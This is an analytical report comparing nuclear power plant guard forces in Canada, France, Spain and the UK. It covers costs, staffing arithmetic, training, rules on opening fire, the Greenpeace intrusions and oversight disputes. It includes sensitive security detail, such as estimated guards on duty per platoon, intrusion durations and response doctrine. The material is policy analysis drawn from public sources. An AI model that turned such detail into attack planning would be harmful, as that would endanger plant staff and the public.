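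The operator's control of the defence matters most when equipment fails. If a critical sensor fails, Canadian rules require the operator to immediately put an equally effective substitute in place. An operator with its own officers can send one to watch the stretch of fence the sensor covered without asking another agency. It can also adjust the barriers, alarms and staffing to work together. This single chain of command lasts only until outside police arrive, so the operator must still agree with them in advance on who does what.

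Responsibility is also clearer when the operator employs the guards. If the force is too weak, the CNSC can fine the operator or order it to correct the problem. A nuclear regulator would probably have less leverage over a police force or an army.

### Objections, and how the regulator answers them

The most serious objection to guards employed by the operator is **commercial pressure**. An operator saves about $715,000 a year by removing one permanent post, and the harm may never become visible because attacks are so rare. Members of the public and environmental groups told the CNSC that the new rules must maintain or strengthen existing security, and that a remote plant should be as secure as one near a city.

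The CNSC replied that operators will have to demonstrate that they meet the standard and that it will assess whether they do. It also bills operators for inspections, so closer scrutiny does not have to come out of a fixed budget. The reply is persuasive only if the tests are realistic, because an operator that can choose its own staffing has a reason to prefer optimistic assumptions about how long its doors will hold. Giving the job to the state would not entirely remove the pressure to save money, since police forces also have budgets.

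The pressure could be worse if the operator used a contractor. Canadian rules allow people under contract to serve as nuclear security officers once they have the right clearance and authorization. The CNSC is concerned that training and licensing for private security vary widely across Canada, and it cites a 2015 government study that mentioned low wages, corrupt training schemes and infiltration by organized crime. Its new training requirement for ordinary security guards is a response to these problems, but it covers lower-security facilities. Power plants rely on stricter vetting of officers.

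**Narrower powers** matter most outside the fence, because an officer's duties under the regulations are at the site. If attackers gather on a public road or thieves escape by car, the operator needs the police. Canada therefore requires a written agreement with an outside force, even where the on-site force is strong. The agreement must cover how the operator calls for help and how the two forces will work together, and they must hold a joint exercise at least every two years.

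**Liability** could make a company too cautious. If an officer shot the wrong person, the officer might be prosecuted and the operator might be sued, so managers might tell officers to hold back. The Canadian rules for high-security sites offer no special immunity. They rely on psychological screening and use-of-force training to make such mistakes less likely, but these don't help an officer who makes a reasonable decision and still ends up in court.

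**Firearms law** can prevent a plant operator from employing armed guards. Canada needed a legal way to give company employees weapons that are otherwise prohibited. In Sweden, the guards began carrying guns nearly seven years after the plant heads' letter. A country that lets only police and soldiers carry suitable weapons would have to change its law first or choose another kind of force.

### How a weakening force would show

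Staff shortages would probably appear first as overtime. If five of the 41 employees who staff the hypothetical eight-person team left and the operator did not replace them, the other 36 would each have to work about 1,950 hours a year instead of 1,710 to keep every post filled, an extra six 40-hour weeks. The roster would look complete, but the people on it would be more tired and have less time for training. Replacements cannot start quickly because they need vetting, three certificates and training.

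An inspector could spot this by comparing vacancies, overtime and cancelled training over several years, especially after the operator had announced savings.

Failed tests are more direct evidence, but the operator largely assesses itself. Under the 2025 rules, it evaluates each drill and exercise and records what needs correcting. It must send the CNSC its record of the joint exercise within 180 days, but it does not have to send the records of its monthly drills. CNSC staff also assess drills and exercises, which should make it harder to hide a bad result. A complete absence of failures would also be a warning sign, because the tests might be too easy.

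Officers' knowledge of the plant is one of the main reasons for an operator to employ its own force, and high turnover would erode that knowledge. If a contractor supplied the officers, many could leave at once when the contract changed hands. Under the old Canadian rules, an operator had to notify the regulator, the CNSC, whenever it revoked an officer's authorization, including when the officer left the job, so the CNSC learned of departures automatically. The 2025 rules require notice only if the officer posed a security risk or had given false information. The CNSC can still ask for the current list of officers at any time, and it could work out how many had left by comparing lists from different years.

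## Gendarmerie units stationed at plants in France and Spain

At French nuclear power plants, the state provides the armed response force and the operator pays for it. Each plant has a platoon of the Gendarmerie nationale, called a *peloton spécialisé de protection de la gendarmerie* (PSPG). EDF, which runs all the country's power reactors, also supplies the guards, sensors and barriers.

### Who does what at an EDF plant

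EDF's own security staff watch for intruders and call the PSPG when they detect an intrusion. The PSPG then goes to the equipment that attackers might want to destroy. Contractors do most of the gate and reception work and patrol between the fences. Dominique Minière, then the EDF executive in charge of nuclear generation, described this division of work in the Assemblée nationale's *La sécurité des installations nucléaires après les intrusions de l’automne 2017* (2018), the transcript of a closed hearing. Witnesses could delete their remarks before publication, so most of the transcript shows the system as officials were willing to present it publicly.

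The PSPG has orders to neutralize terrorists or at least pin them down. According to *Gendarmerie nationale* (Boisserie, 2014), a budget report by a member of parliament, the platoon treats every intrusion as a terrorist attack until it knows otherwise. It gathers around the plant's vital points and deals with people near the fence later. The gendarmes make arrests only after they have ruled out a threat to those points. The IAEA calls this denial of access.

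Reinforcements come from the GIGN, the gendarmerie's national intervention unit, and from its regional detachments. The PSPG alerts the GIGN as soon as a crisis begins. The PSPG's commander directs any other gendarmes who enter the plant until the GIGN arrives and takes command of everyone inside. In serious cases the GIGN can travel in military helicopters kept on permanent alert.

On an ordinary day, the platoon belongs to the gendarmerie of its *département*, the French administrative district, but works under the functional authority of the plant director. Its commander also advises the director on security. Minière called the PSPG the last link in the operator's response and the first in the state's.

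That description fits the way France divides responsibility. A classified national security directive contains the French design basis threat and separates the threats that EDF must be able to handle from those that fall to the state. The energy ministry makes EDF demonstrate that its protection works. General Christian Riac, who headed the ministry's nuclear security department, told the hearing that the PSPG, which EDF pays for but does not employ, meets a responsibility of the operator.

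### The founding orders

The gendarmerie had kept special units for the plants since 1980. Riac joked that within ten years the units had gone from the era of the Renault 4 and the army rifle to the era of counter-terrorism.

Eight of the new platoons were added in 2009, eight in 2010 and two in 2011, and the final two became operational on 1 January 2013. This brought the total to twenty, one for each of EDF's 19 plants at the time and one for Creys-Malville, which EDF was dismantling.

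Each platoon has its own legal basis. *Création du peloton spécialisé de protection de la gendarmerie de Chooz* (Bulletin officiel des armées, 2009) reproduces the order of 28 August 2009 that created the platoon at Chooz, in the Ardennes, from 1 September. The order confirms that the platoon's members have judicial police powers, so they can investigate offences as well as stop them. Canada's nuclear security officers appear to lack such powers.

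### Who pays

EDF and the gendarmerie revised their agreement on 6 November 2013. It consists of a classified operational protocol and a financial agreement under which EDF reimburses the actual cost of the platoons, including pensions, equipment and the subsidies that help local authorities build the platoons' barracks.

For 2013 the bill came to €74.7 million:

| What EDF reimbursed in 2013 | € million |
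| --- | --- |
| Pay and pensions | 57.1 |
| Running costs | 9.9 |
| Equipment | 3.8 |
| Subsidies for barracks | 3.9 |

With 882 gendarmes in the platoons, that is about €85,000 per gendarme a year. Staffing a post around the clock takes about 5.2 people by the earlier calculation, so each such post would have cost EDF roughly €440,000 a year.

By 2018 EDF was spending more than €250 million a year on security staff of all kinds, including over 1,000 gendarmes by Minière's count. If each gendarme still cost about as much as in 2013, they would account for only a third of that total. The rest would have gone to EDF's own security staff and contractors, which reflects how much of the work at a plant does not involve fighting.

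EDF reimburses the gendarmerie at actual cost, which weakens the commercial pressure that is the main worry about company guards. EDF cannot save money by leaving a gendarme's post empty unless the gendarmerie agrees, and the gendarmerie has little financial reason to cut the platoons because EDF pays for them.

Boisserie reports that EDF had been putting off improvements to fences and other passive protection, which he priced at between €500 million and €800 million. EDF argued that the investment would not be worthwhile because the courts punished intruders so lightly. Boisserie had some sympathy with the complaint about the courts but thought EDF should spend the money anyway. By February 2018 EDF had a €750 million programme under way and had spent more than €150 million of it, on earlier detection of intruders, stronger inner fences, explosives detectors and biometric access control.

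The barriers matter to the gendarmes, because even a platoon on site needs time to reach the right building.

### How many gendarmes are on duty

The published number of gendarmes at French plants has risen steadily. In May 2012 the interior ministry, replying to a written question from Morel-A-L'Huissier in *Énergie électrique*, gave a total of 684, in 18 platoons of 38. After reinforcements in 2013 there were 882 in 20 platoons, or about 44 in each. In 2018 EDF gave a figure of more than 1,000, which works out at 50 or more per platoon. Platoon size varies with the size of the site and the number of reactors.

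By the staffing calculation, 38 people can keep about seven on duty at all times, after allowing for leave, sickness and training. A platoon of 44 could keep eight or nine on duty, and a platoon of 50 nearly ten. These are averages from public totals, and the real rosters are secret. Commanders take up some of the posts, but gendarmes have military status and may work longer hours than the calculation assumes.

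French officials knew what attackers can do when they decided the size of the platoons. The gendarmerie and other services studied four attacks on energy and uranium sites abroad between 2010 and 2013, including the one on the In Amenas gas plant in Algeria. The attackers had planned in detail, expected losses, and came in groups of one to forty people with heavy weapons and explosives.

Seven to ten gendarmes could hardly count on defeating the largest of those groups alone, which is probably why their orders allow them to pin attackers down until help comes. That works against sabotage only if the attackers are pinned down before they reach their target, so the platoon's position in the first few minutes matters more than its size.

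### Selection, training and weapons

Gendarmes complete the gendarmerie's basic training before joining a PSPG. Candidates pass a physical and psychological selection, and GIGN instructors then train each new platoon as a group at the plant it will defend. The GIGN retrains the platoon and checks its methods every two years. Gendarmes who will instruct their colleagues take a four-week course with the GIGN, and the platoon's commander and deputies study tactical command.

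A platoon needs specialists: marksmen who can watch from high points, people who can recognise explosives, and people who can bring an intruder down from a crane or roof. Platoons at some sites also need boat pilots. EDF adds its own courses on industrial hazards and radiation, and the gendarmerie trains the platoons to work amid radioactive or chemical contamination.

This answers the part of the case for company guards that rests on their knowledge of the plant. Gendarmes train on the actual buildings and are inside the plants at all times, according to the interior ministry's 2016 reply to another written question, *Énergie nucléaire*, from Le Borgn'.

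The quality of the result is hard to judge from outside. Minière said that exercises in 2016 met their security objectives twice as often as those in 2013. The public can learn very little from this without the 2013 figure, because the rate could have doubled from 45% to a reassuring 90% or from 20% to only 40%. An IAEA advisory team visited one EDF plant in November 2011. Boisserie and Minière both report that it approved of the French model, but Minière's company was the one under review.

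The first gendarmes to respond carry Heckler & Koch assault rifles and wear body armour weighing 15 to 20 kg. The interior minister's January 2012 agreement with EDF also provided for the platoons to have stun guns, but six years later the generals at the hearing argued against taking less-lethal weapons into an intervention.

General Jacques Vire of the gendarmerie explained why. Each weapon has its own legal rules, and a gendarme who meets an unknown figure in the dark would have to choose the right weapon and the right rule at the same time. The platoon trains to stop terrorists and does not practise any response between a warning and a lethal shot. Riac added that a platoon leader may have less than two minutes to decide whether intruders are harmless. He said France would need separate teams, or more people between the fences, to respond more gently.

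Several members of parliament found this unsatisfying and asked why gendarmes could not at least fire something that would hurt without killing. The generals' answer is reasonable for the PSPG but less convincing for the plant as a whole, since Riac's own alternative, more guards in the outer zones, would deal with protesters without changing the platoon's training.

### When a gendarme may shoot

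French law lets uniformed police officers and gendarmes use their weapons when it is absolutely necessary and strictly proportionate. This includes situations where they have given two warnings aloud and have no other way to defend the place they occupy. Gendarmes still have to judge whether a shot is necessary, but they have a rule about defending places, which Canada's nuclear regulations do not give their officers.

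The law goes further at the most sensitive military sites, where a soldier who, after warnings, uses the force needed to stop an intrusion is not criminally liable. Louis Gautier, who headed the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, used this contrast to explain to parliament why gendarmes at a civil plant do not open fire at the fence.

The rules fit the design of EDF's defences, which use several nested barriers to detect and slow intruders while the platoon moves to the vital area. The gendarmes use that time to find out who the intruders are. German plants, in Minière's description, put heavy walls and doors around the reactor, so that the police could take 30 minutes to arrive. At American, Russian and Chinese plants, the defenders can fire on people near the inner fence.

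The drawback is that intruders will sometimes get onto the site. Mario Pain, a senior security official at the ministry responsible for energy, told the hearing that success means stopping them before they reach the vital points, and that this is hard to explain to the public.

### The operators that kept their own armed guards

Other French nuclear operators have no PSPG. The CEA, the state's atomic energy research body, and Orano, the fuel company formerly named Areva, have their own armed teams, called *formations locales de sécurité* (local security units). Gautier compared their members to private guards, but with guns. France strengthened the legal framework for armed private guards in 2017. According to Boisserie's 2014 report, sites that need a specialist unit call on the RAID, the national police's counterpart to the GIGN.

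A single country can use both arrangements because its rules are based on the attackers a site must be able to defeat. An operator can meet that standard with its own staff, as in Canada, or through an agreement with the gendarmerie.

The choices differ partly because gendarmes had been at the power plants since 1980. Scale probably matters too, because EDF's twenty or so sites are broadly similar in design and can share one training course, one set of equipment and one agreement. The CEA's research centres and Orano's factories vary more, and some handle material that a thief might want for a bomb. An on-site team that can seal the exits and wait for the RAID may be enough against theft, but not against sabotage, which these sites must also prepare for.

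Because of this mixture, a crisis at an EDF plant and one at an Orano factory would bring in different units under different agreements. France created a joint command in 2016 partly to deal with this difficulty.

### CoSSeN, the nuclear security command

The *commandement spécialisé pour la sécurité nucléaire* (CoSSeN) is attached to the gendarmerie and answers to the interior and energy ministries. *Le Commandement spécialisé pour la sécurité nucléaire (CoSSeN) fête ses 5 ans*, an article on the defence website Theatrum Belli, dates it to 20 July 2016 and gives it a staff of 64, made up of 30 gendarmes, 15 police officers and about 20 civilians. CoSSeN tries to align the various forces' methods so that agreements between one operator and one force do not constrain anyone in a crisis. It does not command troops during an attack.

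CoSSeN also looks at what ordinary police and gendarmes nearby would need, because they would be among the first to reach a plant from outside and lack the training and equipment of a PSPG.

CoSSeN may have its largest effect on insiders. It now checks people who want access to nuclear sites, which the prefects, the government's local representatives, used to do in their own *départements*. In 2018 EDF was moving from checking its employees every three years to checking them every year. Minière said the company had seen signs of radicalisation among some of its staff. CoSSeN also collects and passes on intelligence, although it is not an intelligence service.

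### What the Greenpeace intrusions tested

No terrorist had attacked a PSPG by the time Boisserie wrote. Greenpeace activists had repeatedly staged peaceful intrusions to draw attention to what the group considers poor security. Gautier counted eight between 2011 and 2017.

In 2011, 42 people entered the Flamanville site, where EDF was building a new reactor. Later that year between 40 and 60 entered four plants and a CEA research centre at the same time. The official accounts are more detailed for the years after that:

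| Date and plant | How far the activists got | Interception, by the state's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2012, Bugey | One man flew in by powered paraglider, dropped a smoke device on a reactor building and landed inside the site | Gendarmes arrested him at once |
| July 2013, Tricastin | 29 people crossed the barriers to hang banners between reactor units | Gendarmes arrested all of them inside |
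| March 2014, Fessenheim | 55 people entered, and 13 climbed onto roofs, including that of a reactor building | The operation took 290 gendarmes |
| October 2017, Cattenom | Through the second fence, to the outside of the vital area | The intrusion lasted 7 minutes 30 seconds |
| November 2017, Cruas-Meysse | Through the second fence, to the outside of the vital area | The intrusion lasted 12 minutes |

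Both sides broadly agree on where the activists ended up in 2017 but disagree about what it means. Press reports put them at the wall around the pools that hold used fuel, and Gautier confirmed that they had reached the foot of the pool building. The pools were also the main focus of Greenpeace's argument. According to a written question by Mélenchon, *Sureté des centrales nucléaires*, on 10 October 2017, shortly before the Cattenom intrusion, Greenpeace gave officials an expert report on the danger to the pools.

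Officials answered that no intruder had ever entered a vital area. Minière concluded that Greenpeace had never exposed a failure in the security system. He also said that the concrete holding the water in the pools is thicker in total than the walls of a reactor building, and that tests with modern weapons had shown no risk to safety, but he gave no details of the tests. Pain said that Greenpeace's report was based on public sources and described shortcomings that the state already knew about and was correcting.

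The two durations for 2017 come from Riac, whose department supervises the system. They measure how long the intrusions lasted. The platoon's first task is to take up positions around the vital equipment, and it may have done so much sooner. The public therefore knows roughly when the activists stopped, but not when interruption, as the term is used in the earlier formula, took place. In a twelve-minute intrusion, the platoon could have been in place after three minutes or could have arrived just as the activists did.

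Officials also used the intrusions to argue for heavier sentences. French courts had usually treated the activists like people who had trespassed in someone's home. The Bugey pilot received a six-month suspended sentence, and Boisserie noted with some irritation that a court had recently given the same sentence to a 19-year-old who dressed as a clown to frighten passers-by. A law of 2 June 2015 created a specific offence of entering a civil nuclear site. The interior ministry hoped the law would help gendarmes tell terrorists from protesters, presumably by deterring protesters. Activists still came in 2017, and no court had applied the law by the time of the hearing.

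### Holding fire: weakness or judgement?

A gendarme who shot a protester at the outer fence would have broken the law without protecting anything. Gendarmes are supposed to hold their fire in the outer zones, so activists getting past two fences without being shot at does not show that armed attackers could have done the same.

Gendarmes face a difficult decision about whether to fire when intruders reach the last wall. Pain, a security official, described an intrusion in which activists began climbing a fuel building, ignored the gendarmes' warnings, and stopped only when the gendarmes readied their rifles. He had asked the platoon's leader what he would have done if they had kept climbing, and the leader replied that nobody would ever know. Gautier interrupted to say that since the 2015 attack on the Bataclan concert hall in Paris, the gendarmes would fire. Pain did not doubt their competence,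 but he expected that one day somebody would make the wrong choice. He left that remark in the transcript, although he was free to edit it.

Émilie Cariou, a member of parliament, objected that an attacker could copy Greenpeace's methods, wear its clothes and telephone ahead to say that Greenpeace was coming. Boisserie had worried that a dangerous person might join a real protest, since the groups are large and international and the organisation cannot vet everyone. Officials reply that a disguise would help an attacker little, because the platoon goes to the vital points whoever the intruders seem to be, and anyone who continues to the last barrier faces gendarmes with rifles. This is a good answer if the gendarmes reach those points before the intruders and are willing to shoot.

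The intrusions don't show whether the second of those conditions is met. They test detection, delay and the speed of the platoon, but not neutralization, because activists give up when someone points a gun at them. They also don't show how the platoon would cope with a crowd and an attack at the same time. At Fessenheim, dealing with 55 peaceful people took 290 gendarmes, far more than any platoon has.

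On balance, the gendarmes' record up to the last wall seems to reflect judgement more than weakness. The public has only officials' assurances about security beyond that wall, and in 2018 two officials gave different answers at the same meeting.

### The parliamentary inquiry of 2018

After the autumn intrusions, the National Assembly, the lower house of the French parliament, set up a committee of inquiry into nuclear safety and security. Paul Christophe chaired the committee and Barbara Pompili drafted its report. The committee had met 48 times when it convened on 28 June 2018 to vote on the report (Assemblée nationale, *Examen du rapport de la commission d’enquête et vote*, 2018). The report, *La sûreté et la sécurité des installations nucléaires* (Christophe and Pompili, 2018), came out on 5 July.

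In principle, the committee could not examine matters that were before the courts, including the intrusions that had prompted it. It also ran into defence secrecy from the start. In a bill they introduced afterwards, Pompili, Christophe and colleagues called the secrecy a major difficulty and proposed a permanent parliamentary delegation for civil nuclear power to remedy it.

Pierre-Franck Chevet, president of the nuclear safety authority, had already suggested at the February hearing that a small cross-party group of parliamentarians should be allowed to hear the details. EDF agreed at once, since it could not publish its evidence and would benefit from having someone credible examine it. Such a group could have asked how long the gendarmes took to reach the vital area, which was the one question the intrusions left open.

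In a reply dated 31 July, EDF (2018) complained that inaccuracies harmed the quality of the inquiry's report, and went through them one by one. When an operator disputes a critical report on a plant's protection, as EDF did here, readers without clearance cannot check the classified part of either account. The proposed delegation was supposed to solve this problem.

### Spain's Guardia Civil units

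Spain adopted a similar arrangement several years after France. In December 2015, Royal Decree 1086/2015 amended the country's 2011 rules on physical protection to provide for response units of the Guardia Civil, Spain's gendarmerie, inside nuclear power plants. Private security guards still work at the plants, so the Spanish units, like the French platoons, supplement the operator's existing guard force.

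The main difference is scale. Spain's seven power reactors are on five sites, while the French gendarmerie created platoons for twenty. Specialist instructors, common equipment and regular checks by a national intervention unit cost much the same to set up for five units as for twenty, so each Spanish plant bears a larger share of the cost. A country with one or two plants would pay even more per plant for the French model, unless it could get the training from a police or military unit that it keeps for other purposes.

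## A dedicated nuclear police force in the United Kingdom

The Civil Nuclear Constabulary (CNC), a national police force whose main task is protecting civil nuclear sites and material, provides the armed response at the United Kingdom's nuclear plants. The country has no gendarmerie, and the guards its nuclear operators employ are unarmed. Operators pay for most of the CNC, much as EDF pays for its gendarmes. But the CNC has to find and train its own recruits and instructors, whereas a French platoon can draw on a large national force for them. The CNC has recently taken on work outside the nuclear industry, partly to sustain itself as old plants close.

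### Constables with one main job

The Energy Act 2004 makes the Civil Nuclear Police Authority, which governs the Civil Nuclear Constabulary (CNC), responsible for policing designated civil nuclear sites and escorting nuclear material in transit. According to the Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026), the force had more than 1,800 officers and staff in March 2026. They worked at 13 sites in England and Scotland, nine of them nuclear, and at three firearms training centres.

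CNC officers are sworn officers of the Crown. Unlike Canada's nuclear security officers, they also work outside their sites, patrolling the surrounding communities and escorting the most sensitive nuclear material by road, rail and sea. In 2025/26 the CNC's Strategic Escort Group guarded a shipment from France to Japan.

The CNC sums up its nuclear mission as "deter, defend, deny, recover". If deterrence fails, officers defend the material or the building and deny attackers access to it. If attackers gain access anyway, the CNC retakes the building or recovers the material. Recovery could still defeat a theft, but after sabotage it could only let emergency crews in to limit the release.

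Operators handle most of the remaining security work. According to the Civil Nuclear Constabulary (CNC) *Annual Business Plan 2026/27*, they are responsible for designing, running and maintaining the security arrangements at their sites. Each operator writes a security plan, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) must approve and the CNC must follow.

Local police forces cover some less sensitive nuclear sites that have no CNC unit. Because their officers have to drive to the site, this arrangement makes sense only where sabotage could not cause a serious radioactive release and there is no material worth stealing for a bomb, or where barriers can delay attackers for a long time.

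Military nuclear sites are outside the CNC's main task, but civil and military sites sometimes work together. Dounreay, a former experimental reactor site on the north coast of Scotland, stands next to Vulcan, where the Ministry of Defence tested submarine reactors. Staff from both sites joined the police and the local council at a 2026 workshop on an attack in the area.

### Who oversees the force

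The Authority answers to the energy secretary for the CNC's performance and also has responsibilities to the operators, who are its customers. The ONR regulates the CNC's nuclear work. The police inspectorate examines the CNC as it does other forces, and the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, licenses the CNC's firearms training.

This gives the CNC, as a police force, more outside scrutiny than a company's guards normally get. The ONR also evaluates demonstration exercises at the sites every year, and it graded all of the 2025/26 exercises "adequate". A grade from an independent body is more informative than EDF's own account of its exercises, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether a site passed easily or barely.

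### What it costs, and who pays

The Authority and each operator agree on how much policing the operator's site needs, and revise the figures every quarter. The energy department pays some costs directly, such as early exit payments to staff. It also lends the Authority money for large purchases, including new Tasers and a new headquarters, and the operators repay the loans through depreciation charges.

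Total spending rose 16%, from £154.1 million in 2024/25 to £178.7 million in 2025/26. Higher pay costs made up £19.7 million of the £24.6 million increase. The Authority attributes them to earlier pay awards, higher pension and national insurance contributions, and the officers who joined to guard the gas sites described below. Only part of the increase therefore paid for more policing. The Authority has approved a revenue budget of £194.5 million for 2026/27.

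Dividing the 2025/26 total by 1,800 gives about £99,000 per employee. At 5.2 people per permanently staffed post, one post would cost just over £500,000 a year. An armed post probably costs more, because the 1,800 include civilian staff who support the officers. The figure also includes the cost of the headquarters, the training centres and the escorts, so it is not directly comparable with the Canadian and French figures in the previous sections.

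Using police officers has not removed the commercial pressure that worries critics of company guards. The Authority says that the operators can afford only limited increases, and it lists overspending among its main risks. Staff account for about three-quarters of its spending, but it has little control over their pay, which depends on national negotiations. In 2025/26 the officers' pay award was 1.4% higher than the Authority had expected.

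A British operator can press the Civil Nuclear Constabulary (CNC) for a cheaper service, but it cannot stop replacing officers who leave, as a company with its own force might. The CNC does the hiring, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation has to accept the security plan. This makes it harder to cut the force quietly, provided the CNC can find enough recruits.

### Keeping the posts filled

The Civil Nuclear Constabulary spent less on pay in 2025/26 than it had budgeted, because it had vacancies and fewer new officers entered training than it had forecast. The money was available, so the shortage was at least partly a recruitment problem. Existing officers have to cover the vacancies until new ones arrive.

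More than 80% of recruits passed the initial training course in 2025/26, a higher proportion than before. At a pass rate of exactly 80%, the CNC would have to train 125 recruits to get 100 officers. Before the course, recruits also need police vetting, which the CNC aims to complete in 23 working days, and baseline security clearance, which it aims to complete in 37. These checks would take 12 weeks if one followed the other. If many officers resigned at once, a site could therefore be short of officers for months even if plenty of people applied.

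The CNC measures its readiness by "deployability", the share of officers available for operational duty. It reports that the share stayed above 90% throughout 2025/26. Its plan for 2026/27 sets targets of 90% of the officers it employs and 80% of the number it is supposed to have. The first target does not count vacant posts.

Suppose a unit should have 100 officers but employs 88, of whom 80 can deploy. It would meet both targets, because the 80 are 91% of the officers it employs and 80% of its full establishment. The shortfall of 20 officers matters little if the planners allowed for it when they set the establishment at 100. If they assumed that nearly everyone would be available, the remaining officers would have to work longer hours or leave posts empty. Neither percentage shows how many posts were filled at each hour of the night, which a regulator would want to know.

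The number of officers in the force rose by more than 10% in six years, according to a News & Star report summarised in nuclear-news' *Officer numbers rise at Civil Nuclear Constabulary* (2026). The transfer of more than 100 officers for the gas sites could account for most of that increase, since 10% growth in a force with fewer than 1,800 officers is at most about 160 people. The increase is therefore weak evidence about whether the nuclear sites have become easier to staff.

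Plant closures make staffing harder. During 2025/26 the CNC stopped policing Hunterston B in Scotland and Hinkley Point B in Somerset, and it was preparing to leave Harwell in Oxfordshire. Officers at Hinkley Point B could move to Hinkley Point C, the new plant next door, but few closing sites have a replacement beside them. Officers who know that their unit will disband have good reason to look for another job early, but the site needs protection until the force withdraws. The Authority expects more officers to leave as closures approach, and has drawn up a plan to retain them.

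The CNC has to recruit and train officers before a new plant needs them, but construction dates move. If it hires too early, the operator pays for officers the site doesn't need yet, and if it hires too late, the site may have to wait for protection. A national force can ease this by transferring officers between sites, although those with families in Somerset, for example, may not want to move to Suffolk.

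Training capacity is another limit. The Authority rates the shortage of adequate firearms training facilities in the south of England at 17 on a risk scale that runs to 25. It has finished improving the indoor facilities but not the outdoor ones, and has approved a short lease on alternatives. The shortage affects experienced officers as well as recruits, because officers have to keep training throughout their careers.

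To guard against insider threats in its own ranks, the CNC has added senior detectives to its professional standards and vetting teams, and has a unit that investigates corruption. This work became more urgent for every British force after serving officers committed serious crimes. The Authority acknowledges that these crimes have damaged public trust.

### Officers on loan

The CNC's main job is nuclear security, but it also provides more than 60% of the extra armed officers British police can call on in a national emergency. Its officers have helped protect state visits, including those of Presidents Macron and Trump in 2025. In March 2026, officers from Dungeness trained with Kent Police at the Channel Tunnel.

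These assignments help retain officers, because they offer variety to people who may otherwise spend years preparing for an attack that never comes. The Authority mentions "role enrichment" as one of the benefits. The assignments also give officers practice working with the forces that would reinforce them at a nuclear site.

But a terrorist campaign could create a need for officers in the cities and raise the threat to nuclear plants at the same time. The CNC would then have to decide how many officers it could spare. In 2025/26 its officers worked just over 150 shifts for the national reserve, or fewer than one every two days across the whole force, which is too few to have weakened the sites much. A real emergency could require far more. An officer on duty in London can't take part in a five-minute response at a plant in Cumbria, so the CNC has to keep the number of officers that the security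 plans require at each site before it sends any elsewhere.

### From nuclear plants to gas terminals

On 1 April 2025 the CNC took over armed protection of four gas facilities: St Fergus and Garlogie in north-east Scotland, Easington in East Yorkshire and Bacton in Norfolk. More than 100 officers moved to the CNC from the Ministry of Defence Police, which mainly protects military sites.

The CNC could do this because the Energy Act 2023 amended the 2004 Act to let the force provide armed protection beyond the nuclear sector. Not every organisation that wants this protection can have it. The Civil Nuclear Police Authority describes the wider work as a service "in the interests of national security" and refers to the gas facilities as designated sites. Funding must also be agreed with the relevant government department or customer, and for the gas facilities it comes under the Counter-Terrorism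 Act 2008 as well as the amended Energy Act.

The CNC's purpose at these facilities is to prevent a risk to life or "serious disruption to essential services". The British extension therefore allows armed protection of a site because the country depends on what it supplies, a reason the IAEA's guidance leaves out.

The CNC also promises less at the gas facilities. Its mission there is to "detect, deter and respond", while at nuclear sites it also commits to denying attackers access and recovering what they seize. At the gas facilities, it undertakes to deter attacks "within existing resources" and to support the response of local police. A visible armed patrol may persuade attackers to go elsewhere, and officers who spot someone studying the site may stop an attack before it begins. But the CNC does not commit to defeating a determined group there on its own, although it does at a nuclear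 plant.

The CNC took over in two phases, starting with initial operating capability and reaching full operating capability during 2025/26, after integrating and training the new officers. It met its deployability target throughout the year, and the ONR found no nuclear site inadequate in the annual exercises. On the published evidence, the extra work did not weaken the CNC's original mission.

The transfer was an unusually easy way to expand because experienced armed officers came with the work. To protect a site that had never had armed police, such as a data centre, the CNC would have to train new recruits on courses that could not fill every place in 2025/26, or move officers from the sites it already protects.

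New customers would appeal to the operators because they would share the CNC's costs. The CNC needs a headquarters, vetting staff and firearms instructors however many sites it has. If these cost £26 million a year (an invented figure), split equally, each site would pay about £2.9 million with nine sites and £2 million with thirteen. The real saving would be smaller, since more officers need more instructors and vetting. New customers could also keep officers employed when a nuclear site closes, if the officers are willing to move.

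The CNC has continued to look for such work. It ran a pilot scheme for protecting ships, and it is now authorized to put armed officers on British-flagged cross-Channel ferries. Its future could also depend on a wider police reorganization. The government has proposed fewer, larger forces and a National Police Force that would take over counter-terrorism. The CNC is outside the first review, but its chief constable, Simon Chesterman, is discussing with the Home Office how the CNC might fit in.

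### The 2026 dispute over armed escorts

While the CNC was expanding, part of the nuclear industry was asking to use it less. In January 2025 the prime minister commissioned a taskforce under the economist John Fingleton to modernise nuclear regulation. It made 47 recommendations that November, according to the UK Government, and the Chancellor accepted all of them in principle. In *Implementing the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce Review* (HM Treasury, 2026), a letter to nuclear chief executives, the Chancellor called for "substantial change" from industry as well as regulators and promised to carry out the government's measures by December 2027.

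Nuclear Transport Solutions, which moves much of Britain's nuclear material, responded to the review by proposing to end mandatory CNC escorts "where they do not provide a proportionate security benefit". The company belongs to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), the public body responsible for cleaning up Britain's oldest nuclear sites. nuclear-news' *Plans to reduce armed Civil Nuclear Constabulary escorts* (2026), which reproduces a local newspaper report, gives the expected savings as 10 to 20% of the cost and four to eight weeks of planning. These estimates assume that the company would adjust its security measures to each shipment, not abolish them.

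The industry argues that the present rules treat shipments with different risks the same way. The regulator prescribes an armed escort for some shipments even when the NDA considers both the route and the material to be lower risk. According to London Business News' *Dirty bomb fears grow as Britain considers cutting nuclear shipment guards*, industry leaders add that the requirements were developed mainly for fixed sites and that the threats that must be assumed are "unrealistic against a maritime setting". Under the proposal, Nuclear Transport Solutions would choose the protection for each shipment but would still have to meet the regulator's requirements. In the IAEA's terms, this would replace a prescriptive rule with a performance-based one.

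Matt Okuhara, who served in the CNC from 2006 to 2012, called the proposal "a bad idea". He argued that the material needs guarding because a thief could use it in a dirty bomb or to poison people. A strong force should deter anyone from trying. This argument is a good reason to keep armed officers with plutonium or highly radioactive sources, but it is weaker for a heavy container of low-activity waste, which would be hard to steal and of little use to a thief. The industry says it wants flexibility for lower-risk shipments. Press accounts do not list the shipments that would lose their escort, so the public cannot tell how much of Okuhara's criticism applies.

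Rob Jordan of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, thinks Russia might damage a lorry or block a convoy to embarrass the government, even if this created no significant danger. A risk assessment that counted only theft and radiation would miss that motive. Still, his concern is a stronger reason to plan for disruption than to give every shipment an armed escort, since ordinary police can clear a blocked road and a better route might avoid one.

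The CNC replied that the risk to the nuclear sector and other critical infrastructure was the highest for many years, and that it would match its protection to the threat. The CNC and Nuclear Transport Solutions both have a financial interest in the outcome, because Nuclear Transport Solutions pays for the escorts that the CNC provides. This interest doesn't make either of them wrong, but it is a reason for someone else to decide which shipments qualify as lower risk.

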